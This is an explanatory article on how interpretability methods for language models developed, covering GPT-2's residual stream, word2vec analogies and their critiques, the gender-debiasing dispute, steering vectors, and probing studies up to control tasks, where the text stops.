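# How interpretability methods for language models developed, from word2vec analogies to sparse autoencoders

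## What can be read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or word fragment, that could come next. Developers design the network and its training procedure, and training then sets the network's parameters. Even a model now considered small has more than a billion parameters, and no document records what any of them does. Interpretability research tries to find out by examining the numbers a network computes between input and output. Its methods range from measuring the angle between two word vectors to splitting a network's internal state into millions of components.

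Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every word and can use the vectors of all earlier words directly, whereas older recurrent networks read words one at a time and combined them into a single running state.

### One prompt through GPT-2

A good next word for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, whereas "is" would agree with the nearer noun, "cabinet". The example model is GPT-2 1558M, the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 1.56 billion parameters.

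A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, mostly English words (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). Common words are usually one token each, so this prompt has five tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a row of 1,600 numbers in the embedding matrix. The matrix has one row per vocabulary item. The model then adds a second vector for the token's position. The five sums form the start of the residual stream, which holds one vector of 1,600 numbers per token. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them.

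Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers, unless one of them adds the negative and so cancels it. GPT-2 1558M has 48 layers, each with an attention part and a part called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). If *h* is the stream before a layer, the layer computes

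*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

and passes *h″* on. Before each part takes its input, a step called layer normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale.

Attention moves information between tokens through heads that run in parallel. This model has 25 heads per layer, according to the code documentation *gpt config*. They divide the 1,600 dimensions evenly, so each works with vectors of 64 numbers. At "cabinet", a head computes a query from the stream. It also computes a key and a value at "cabinet" and at each earlier token. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides it by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function turns the five resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the five values using these weights, expands the average from 64 numbers to 1,600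 with an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet".

If a head gives "keys" a weight of 0.9, most of what it adds at "cabinet" comes from the residual stream at "keys" and may include the information that the subject is plural. The query and key vectors determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable operations.

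The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Modular's *Step 01*, a tutorial that rebuilds GPT-2 in code, sets the MLP's width by default to four times the embedding dimension, which gives 6,400 neurons per layer here. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, which in its simplest form replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales the neuron's output vector, and the MLP adds all 6,400 scaled output vectors to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a memory lookup in which the input vectors detect patterns and the output vectors are what a match retrieves.

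After the last layer, the unembedding matrix (1,600 by 50,257) turns the stream at "cabinet" into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 this matrix is the embedding matrix transposed, so a token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's embedding. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if "are" has a logit 2 higher than "is", it is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other 50,255 scores are.

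Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without layers can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Without its 48 layers, the model could not use the plural in "keys" to predict the word after "cabinet".

| Part | Size in GPT-2 1558M | Numbers computed for five tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | 1,600 per token | 8,000 |
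| Residual stream after each layer | 48 × 1,600 per token | 384,000 |
| Attention weights | 1,200 heads | 18,000 |
| MLP neurons | 48 × 6,400 per token | 1,536,000 |
| Logits | 50,257 per token | 251,285 |

The logits row includes all five positions because the model predicts a next token at each one, but only the prediction at "cabinet" continues the prompt.

Since every part adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, the logit of "are" is a sum with one term from the embedding, one from each of the 1,200 heads and one from each of the 48 MLPs, plus constants. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum and note that it can be used to find the components behind a prediction. The sum treats the scale factor in the final layer normalisation as fixed, which is a simplification. It also counts only direct contributions. A head in layer 5 may matter mainly because it changes the output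 of a head in layer 30, and the sum includes that effect in the later head's term.

Later models keep the residual stream and the additive layers but change other details. For example, Llama 3 uses a different form of attention, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a set of "experts".

An experimenter who has the weights can record all of these roughly 2.2 million numbers and repeat the run at will. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that this removes a common obstacle in causal research, variables that nobody can measure. The hard part is finding the simple regularities among so many numbers.

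### Vectors and directions

A vector of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. The dot product of two vectors is large when both arrows are long and point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

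cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

It runs from −1 to 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a dot product of 50 and lengths of 5 and 10, so their cosine similarity is 1. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Intuition from two dimensions misleads in one respect. Two vectors drawn at random in 1,600 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of typically about 0.025 in size, so a value of 0.3 between two activations can be a strong relation even though it looks weak. (Activations are not random draws, so this is a loose benchmark.)

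*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a vector might encode properties like "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" for the token "dog". Much of the field assumes that a concept of this kind corresponds to a direction in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the dot product of an activation with the direction should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation should shift the model's behaviour accordingly.

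Let *p* be a direction of length 1 for "plural", and suppose its dot product with the stream is 4 at "keys" and −1 at "key". We can then distinguish the two words with one dot product. Subtracting 5*p* from the stream at "keys" lowers the dot product there to −1, and if the hypothesis holds for this concept, the model should then tend to predict "is".

Under the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions. The weak version is limited to some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces. They call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

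Researchers look for directions in the residual stream rather than reading its 1,600 coordinates one by one because nothing makes the individual coordinates special. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, every coordinate would change but the model would give exactly the same outputs. Rotating the neuron activations would alter the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own. Directions in the stream may also keep their meaning from one layer to the next, because layers only add to it.

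### Reading and intervening

Reading means running the model unchanged, recording its activations and looking for patterns in them. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property, such as singular or plural, from activations. Intervening means changing an activation mid-run, letting the run continue, and comparing the output with that of the unchanged run.

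The two can give opposite answers, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does. Geiger and colleagues constructed a tiny network that adds three digits *i*, *j* and *k*. It fits in two lines:

```
hidden values:  a = i + j     b = i + j + k     c = k
output:         0·a + 1·b + 0·c
```

For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On every input, *a* equals *i* + *j* and *c* equals *k*, but the network does not add them to get its output. If it did, an intervention that sets *a* to 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because *a* has an output weight of zero. Someone who only read the hidden values would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits and then the third.

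Training can produce a network that encodes a property its task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander and colleagues, 2020) found this in controlled tests with synthetic data, where probes extracted such properties with high accuracy. In a large model, early layers may compute something that later layers never use. A probe may also detect a different property from the one it is meant to detect. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe can succeed by detecting word frequency.

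Interventions also have weaknesses. Removing one property from an activation is rarely clean, since some of it may survive or other properties may be removed with it, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. An unchanged output is also ambiguous. Ravichander and colleagues infer from it that the model does not need the property for the task. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may still use the property, with a redundant copy or another pathway compensating after the removal. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that the property is not needed, but not the stronger conclusion that it is not used. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run, avoids the removal step.

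### Three questions for every method

These difficulties raise three questions about any method. Is the information in the model? Does the model use it? How much of the model's computation does the explanation cover?

Presence is the easiest of these to establish, and in one sense too easy. The embeddings determine the prompt, so a powerful enough classifier could work out from them anything that follows from the prompt, including whether its subject is plural. We would learn little about the model from that success, because the classifier would have done the computation itself. A useful test therefore restricts the classifier, for instance to a single dot product, and checks whether it still succeeds.

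To test whether a model uses a component, Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Necessity is how much performance falls when an experimenter replaces the component's activation with a neutral value. Sufficiency is how much performance remains when the experimenter replaces everything else instead. They score necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the replacement to performance before it. Suppose a model chooses correctly between "is" and "are" on 90% of prompts, and on 60% after the replacement. The score is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33. But guessing would give 50%, so the replacement has removed three quarters of the model's advantage over chance. The same experiment can look like weak or strong evidence depending on the measure, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

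Impressive results often have narrow coverage. An account of how a model processes "The keys to the cabinet" may fail on questions, longer sentences or irregular plurals. Even for one behaviour, it may leave out components that contribute to it. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. It is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

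Rigour is how hard it would be for something else, such as an overly powerful classifier, a lucky choice of examples or a correlated property, to produce the same evidence of presence or use. Evidence that disappears under a new random seed or a paraphrase of the prompt is not very rigorous. An explanation that passes demanding tests of use can reasonably be called faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Reach concerns coverage, and includes the size of the model, the range of behaviour and the share of the computation. The adding network permits complete rigour, since anyone can check every weight, but it has three hidden values and does one thing. A probe on a large commercial model has far more reach in model size but may have very little rigour about use.

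How much rigour an interpretability method needs depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection, where a probe only has to trigger at the right time, whether or not the model itself relies on the signal. They do not accept a probe alone as an explanation of how the model reaches its output.

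## Word-vector analogies, from 2013

The first directions to attract wide interest were in word embeddings. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that subtracting one word's vector from another's can isolate the relation between the words. "Apples" minus "apple" gives nearly the same vector as "cars" minus "car", although the network was given no explicit information about plurals. If these differences, or offsets, are constant across pairs, they can be used to solve analogies.

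Turney and Littman (2005) had already built a program that correctly answered 47% of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Guessing among the five options gives 20%, and the average college-bound student gets about 57%. The 2013 version of the task has no options, so the program must find the answer in its whole vocabulary.

### The rule, with small numbers

For the question "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", the rule computes *b* − *a* + *c* and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, leaving out the three words in the question:

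answer = argmax over *x* ∉ {*a*, *b*, *c*} of cos(*x*, *b* − *a* + *c*)

"Man is to woman as king is to what?" becomes woman − man + king, which is the famous sum king − man + woman in a different order. Real word vectors have hundreds of entries, but three invented ones are enough to follow the steps:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "king" | Cosine with king − man + woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
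| man | (1, 1, 4) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| woman | (1, 0, 4) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| king | (5, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| queen | (4, −1, 2) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| prince | (4, 1, −1) | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The sum is (5, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 4) + (1, 0, 4) = (5, 0, 1). The nearest neighbour of "king" is "prince", and adding the offset moves "queen" ahead of it. But the word closest to the sum is "king" itself, so the rule returns "queen" only because it excludes "king" as an answer.

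### From recurrent networks to word2vec

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took their vectors from recurrent networks trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They tested them on 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". The longest vectors, which combined several networks and had 1,600 entries, gave the right word for 39.6% of the questions (62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives). Random guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time. Latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word counts, answered at most 16.5% of the questions correctly when trained on the same text.

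One such network took about eight weeks to train on a single processor. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) removed the nonlinear hidden layer, which accounted for most of the computation. The paper's two simplified models are usually called word2vec, after the software package. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, while the skip-gram model predicts the neighbours from the word.

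Skip-gram has two vectors for each word: *v* for when the word is at the centre, and *u* for when it is a neighbour. In transformer terms, *v* plays the part of the embedding and *u* that of a column of the unembedding matrix, with no layers in between. A softmax over the whole vocabulary would be slow to train, because it needs a score for every word at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided this with negative sampling. For a word *w* and a neighbour *c* that occurs next to it in the text, training maximises

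log σ(*v*<sub>w</sub>·*u*<sub>c</sub>) + Σ<sub>i=1…k</sub> E[log σ(−*v*<sub>w</sub>·*u*<sub>nᵢ</sub>)],  where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−x</sup>)

and each *n*ᵢ is a random word. The first term raises the dot product of the word with its real neighbour, while the second lowers its dot products with *k* random words. Values of *k* between 5 and 20 worked well for small datasets, and 2 to 5 for large ones. The random words come up in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often.

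Training also skips many occurrences of very common words, because seeing "France" next to "the" is less informative than seeing it next to "Paris". With *k* = 5, this cut training time from 38 to 14 minutes and barely changed accuracy on analogies (59% without skipping, 60% with it). The training objective does not involve analogies or offsets.

The first word2vec paper came with a new test of 8,869 semantic questions (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 syntactic ones. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. With the same 320 million words of training text and 640 entries per vector, the models compared as follows:

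| Model | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

A larger skip-gram model, with 1,000 entries per vector and trained on 6 billion words of news, reached 65.6% accuracy overall. The second paper added 3,218 questions about phrases, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to Toronto Maple Leafs", and a model trained on 33 billion words answered 72% of them correctly. Both papers mention in brackets that the search for an answer excludes the words in the question.

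The test is smaller than its number of questions suggests, because Mikolov and colleagues formed the questions by combining word pairs with one another. They got about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities, and the 506 questions on gender equal the number of ordered combinations of 23 pairs. The model made some errors in the kind of answer it gave and others in the facts. Given "copper" and "Cu", it answered "plutonium" for "uranium" instead of a chemical symbol, and given "Japan" and "sushi", it matched "France" with "tapas".

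Simply adding two word vectors also gave sensible results. In the second paper, the closest word to "Vietnam" plus "capital" is "Hanoi". For "Russian" plus "river", the closest is "Moscow", followed by "Volga River". Mikolov and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. A word's vector determines the logarithms of its neighbours' probabilities, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies their probability distributions. The product is high for words that are likely to appear near both.

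### Why offsets can work

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products the skip-gram objective favours. Write *x* for the dot product *v*<sub>w</sub>·*u*<sub>c</sub>, #(*w*, *c*) for the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, #(*w*) and #(*c*) for the separate counts, and |*D*| for the total number of pairs. If the random words follow plain word frequencies, without the power of 3/4, the terms of the objective that contain *x* are

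#(*w*, *c*) log σ(*x*) + *k* · #(*w*) · #(*c*)/|*D*| · log σ(−*x*)

Setting the derivative to zero and solving gives

*x* = log[ #(*w*, *c*) · |*D*| / (#(*w*) · #(*c*)) ] − log *k*

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, a measure that linguists had used since 1990. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, "France" is the word in 1,000 of them, "Paris" is the neighbour in 500, and the two occur together 50 times. By chance, they would occur together 0.5 times, so the ratio is 100 and the PMI is log 100 ≈ 4.6. With *k* = 5, the ideal dot product is 4.6 − log 5 ≈ 3.0.

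Skip-gram therefore compresses a huge table of PMI values into two much smaller tables of vectors. The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every value in the PMI table. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, 1,000 dimensions were too few to do this for 189,533 words, and the trained vectors ended 6% to 7% away from the best possible value of the objective.

Offsets follow with a little more algebra. The PMI of *w* and *c* equals log *p*(*c*|*w*) − log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*|*w*) is the probability of finding *c* near *w*. When we subtract the values for two words, the terms they share cancel:

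PMI(woman, *c*) − PMI(man, *c*) = log[ *p*(*c*|woman) / *p*(*c*|man) ]

Suppose "dress" is four times as likely to appear near "woman" as near "man". If it is also four times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king", then the offsets woman − man and queen − king have the same dot product with the vector *u*<sub>dress</sub>. If the ratios match for every neighbour *c*, the offsets have the same dot product with every vector *u*<sub>c</sub>. The offsets must then be identical, as long as the *u* vectors span the whole space.

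Word-vector analogies hold only approximately in real text. "Queen" is also a rock band and a chess piece, and word2vec has one vector for all its senses (later work on sparse coding tried to separate such senses). In the account Allen and Hospedales (2019) gave in *Analogies Explained*, the analogy holds when "king" and "woman" together predict the same neighbours as "man" and "queen" together. They wrote the gap between the "queen" vector and king − man + woman as a sum of error terms, one for the difference between the two predictions and others for statistical dependence among the words in each set. An earlier proof by Arora and colleagues (2016) assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which real ones do not. The newer proof drops that assumption, but it still cannot be used to predict which relations in a language have small errors.

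If analogies work because of the statistics of text, they should also work without a neural network. Levy and Goldberg tested this with the PMI table itself, keeping only its positive entries and using a multiplicative variant of the rule. The table scored 65.5% on the word2vec questions, compared with 61.9% for the best skip-gram vectors. On the 8,000 grammatical questions, however, skip-gram led by 62.7% to 46.6%, even though the table nearly reached the optimum of skip-gram's own objective. Closeness to that optimum therefore cannot fully explain how well analogies work. Levy and Goldberg suspect that skip-gram does better on the grammatical questions because it gives frequent pairs more weight when it cannot fit every pair exactly.

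Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied the compromise directly. They replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial approximation that holds near zero, where the vectors start, and solved the training process exactly. The table that this version compresses has the entries

[*p*(*w*, *c*) − *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)] / ½[*p*(*w*, *c*) + *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)]

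These values are close to the PMI for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts. For pairs that never occur, they equal −2, where the PMI would be minus infinity. The vectors learn the main directions of this table one at a time, strongest first, until they run out of dimensions. On Wikipedia text, the top directions correspond to recognisable topics, and the directions for more abstract relations take shape as training adds to them. This theory describes a close relative of word2vec and does not necessarily apply to transformers, because it leaves out their layers.

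### What the analogy test measures

These theories explain how constant offsets could arise, but a high score on the test is weak evidence that the offsets exist. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the word2vec questions without excluding the question words. The nearest vector was *c* in 93% of cases and *b* in another 5%. As in the invented example, the typical answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" would be "king". Linzen concedes that a person would also rule out the question words, but a person's answer is not supposed to be evidence about the geometry of a vector space.

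He then tried baselines that use less information. One ignores *a* and *b* and returns the nearest neighbour of *c*. It was right for 70% of plurals, because a noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour. Reversing the offset, with *c* − (*b* − *a*), still gave the correct plural in 45% of cases. Over all categories, in vectors trained with a window of five words on each side, the full rule scored 60%. That is 36 points above the nearest-neighbour baseline and 29 points above a second baseline, which drops *a* and uses *b* + *c*. So the offset helps, but the second baseline gets roughly half the full rule's score without it.

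The analogies were also less accurate in reverse. A constant offset from city to state should work equally well from state to city with its sign changed, but accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17%. Several cities share a state, so their offsets cannot all be the same, which could explain this drop. It does not explain why accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, since each country has one capital.

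*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) extended the criticism to a harder test, with 40 relations, 50 word pairs per relation and 98,000 questions. The paper tested word2vec and GloVe, another popular set of word vectors. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer was already close to *c*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GloVe scored 0.59 on inflections ("follow" to "follows"), 0.26 on encyclopedic relations ("Athens" to "Greece") and 0.08 on derived words ("mad" to "madness").

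In one of their examples, they kept "marry" as *c* and "remarry" as the correct answer, and took the offset from each of ten other pairs of verbs with and without the prefix "re-". Any variation in the results therefore had to come from the offsets. Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" led to "remarry". The other nine led to "marries", "marrying", "eloped", "betrothed" and "fiancée".

Excluding the question words can also lower a score unfairly. For "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is "white", which is excluded because it appears in the question. More importantly, the vectors may contain a relation even when the offset gives a wrong answer. Rogers and colleagues recount that in 2016 Drozd and colleagues recovered some of the relations the offset had missed, using a classifier that learns from many word pairs at once. To find "queen", their method looks for the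 word nearest to "king" among those it classifies as female. It does just as well when the question words are allowed as answers.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) takes a more direct approach, comparing the offsets with one another instead of searching for a nearest word. The offsets from countries to capitals may all point roughly the same way simply because countries and capitals are different classes of word. In that case, mismatched pairs such as France–London and China–Ottawa would show the same pattern. For the relation to be regular, correctly matched pairs must agree with one another more than mismatched ones do. The usual score mixes this property with the general difference between classes, but the paper measures them separately. Several popular sets of word vectors pass this stricter test, so the regularities that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in 2013 seem to be real, although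 the usual analogy test cannot establish this.

### The dispute over the gender direction

A dispute over gender bias turned on exactly these details. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and found that a single direction *g* accounted for most of the variation in their differences. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "programmer", they removed this direction:

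*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g*) *g*

When *g* has length 1, the dot product of *w*′ and *g* is zero. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally far from every neutral word. To test the method, they generated 150 pairs analogous to "she" and "he" and showed them to crowd workers. Most workers judged 19% of the pairs to be stereotypes before the removal and 6% afterwards.

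Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) disputed that debiasing had succeeded. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and used a clustering algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with about 89% accuracy. "Nurse" no longer had a component along *g*, but it was still close to other words that had leaned the same way. Although the direction was a good indicator of gender, removing it left most of the gender information in place.

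The title analogy has a separate problem. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) pointed out that the standard rule excludes the input words, so it cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with "doctor". When they removed this restriction, the answer was "doctor", and the same query with "computer programmer" returned "computer programmer". The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate pairs also rules out such answers, because it only considers pairs of two different words.

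This discredits the best-known examples as evidence of bias, but it does not show that the vectors are unbiased, and Nissim and colleagues do not claim that it does. Linzen's 93% also weakens any case that they are unbiased, because an unrestricted search returns *c* for almost any offset, so getting "doctor" back reveals very little. The clustering result is much better evidence, because it involves no analogies and no excluded answers. It also shows why claims about directions need a stricter test. Reading a concept from a direction is enough to show that the direction carries it, but to show that the concept lies only there, one has to remove the direction and search what remains.

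### From offsets to steering vectors

Interest in fixed word vectors faded once models computed a new vector for each word in each context, but vector arithmetic remained in use. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace two later methods, task vectors and steering vectors, to vector analogies.

A task vector is a model's parameters after fine-tuning (further training on one task) minus its parameters before. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) added this vector to the original model to give it the new skill, and subtracted it to suppress the corresponding behaviour. They also built analogies from tasks, estimating a fourth task's vector as *b* − *a* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the vectors of three other tasks.

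Steering applies the same vector arithmetic to a language model's activations. In *Activation Addition*, Turner and colleagues (2023) recorded the residual-stream activations of GPT-2 1558M at layer 6 for the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the second set from the first. They then added five times the difference to the stream while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuations became affectionate.

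A steering vector, like the direction from man to woman, comes from a contrast between two words. Researchers test it by adding it to the model's activations as the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Unlike the analogy test, this does not exclude any words as answers or risk finding a nearest neighbour by accident. A convincing experiment still needs a baseline, such as a random vector of the same length, because adding any large enough vector will change what a model writes. Later work also compares steering vectors with the features of sparse autoencoders.

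The second word2vec paper suggested that even nonlinear models tend to learn word vectors with a linear structure, an early form of the linear representation hypothesis that fits the success of steering. Its evidence was that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, also got better at analogies with more training text. The linear structure therefore did not seem to depend on skip-gram itself being almost linear.

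Research on relations between words has moved from offsets to probes. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They placed each pair in neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained linear probes to classify the relation from a model's activations. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the best layer were 98% accurate for opposites, 84% for a more specific term ("dog" to "beagle"), 75% for a more general one ("dog" to "animal") and 74% for synonyms. In Pythia-70M, which is less than a hundredth of the size, the figures were 68%, 58%, 54% and 49%.

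Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts, and earlier studies had found that the offset rule did especially poorly on both opposites and synonyms. The probes work on activations averaged over the whole sentence, so they do not show that opposites share a constant offset. Diera and Scherp could also reliably shift the probe's output in the Llama model by changing small sets of sparse-autoencoder features. They measured the effect only on the probe, not on the words the model predicts.

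## Probes, single neurons and attention maps, 2015–2021

To build a probe, researchers run labelled text through a model without changing its parameters. They record the vector *h* at each word in one layer, and train the probe to predict the word's label from *h* alone. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, a linear probe computes

softmax(*A h* + *b*)

where *A* has one row per tag. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, *A* has 46,080 weights, and training adjusts only these and the 45 constants in *b*. The result is the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

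In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt points out that researchers usually want to know whether a model has learned a property, but a probe's accuracy shows whether the model encodes the property in a form that this kind of probe can extract. Low accuracy may only mean that they chose the wrong kind of probe.

### The sentiment neuron

A probe can sometimes use the activation of a single unit. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues found units in recurrent networks that tracked the position within a line, or whether the text was inside quotation marks. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a unit that tracked sentiment, a more abstract property. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). Training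 took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

Radford and colleagues then trained linear probes on the network's final state to separate positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on one standout unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. They took the small gap to mean that this unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. That does not quite follow, because the other 4,095 units could hold a second copy of the same information, which a probe on all 4,096 would not reveal.

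They also fixed the unit's value at every step while the network generated text. At 1, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The evidence is a set of random samples rather than a measured success rate, but it shows that the unit affects the output, which the 92.30% result alone could not show.

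It is unclear why sentiment ended up in a single unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network's gates, which act on each unit separately, may favour this arrangement. Few neurons are this easy to interpret, and many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### Syntax trees as distances

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole parse trees, rather than single labels, in the representations of ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words. In a parse tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word right before "was", is four links away from it.

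The probe is a matrix *B* that transforms every word's vector. The squared distance between words *i* and *j* is then

*d*<sub>B</sub>(*h*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>j</sub>)² = (*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>))ᵀ (*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>))

and training adjusts *B* to bring this value as close as possible to the tree distance for all pairs of words. Squared distances suit trees because steps at right angles add up by Pythagoras's theorem. If *B* puts "was" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared distance from "was" to "store" is 4, as it should be.

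To recover a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning connected all its words using the shortest possible total distance. They then counted how many links matched the human annotation:

| Source of the vectors | Correct links |
| --- | --- |
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
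| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline because it mixes in context just as ELMo's first layer does, so the 17-point gap between them comes from ELMo's training. Accuracy stopped improving once *B* mapped the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large.

Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly recover more links. They chose a stricter hypothesis, that one linear transformation makes the distances between all pairs of words match their distances in the tree. This resembles the claim that word vectors encode analogies as constant offsets. Both concern what the vectors contain, and the probe does not show whether BERT uses these distances to fill in words.

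### Random labels as a control

A probe trained on labels can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much this happens in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each distinct word a fixed random tag. "Cabinet", for example, might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

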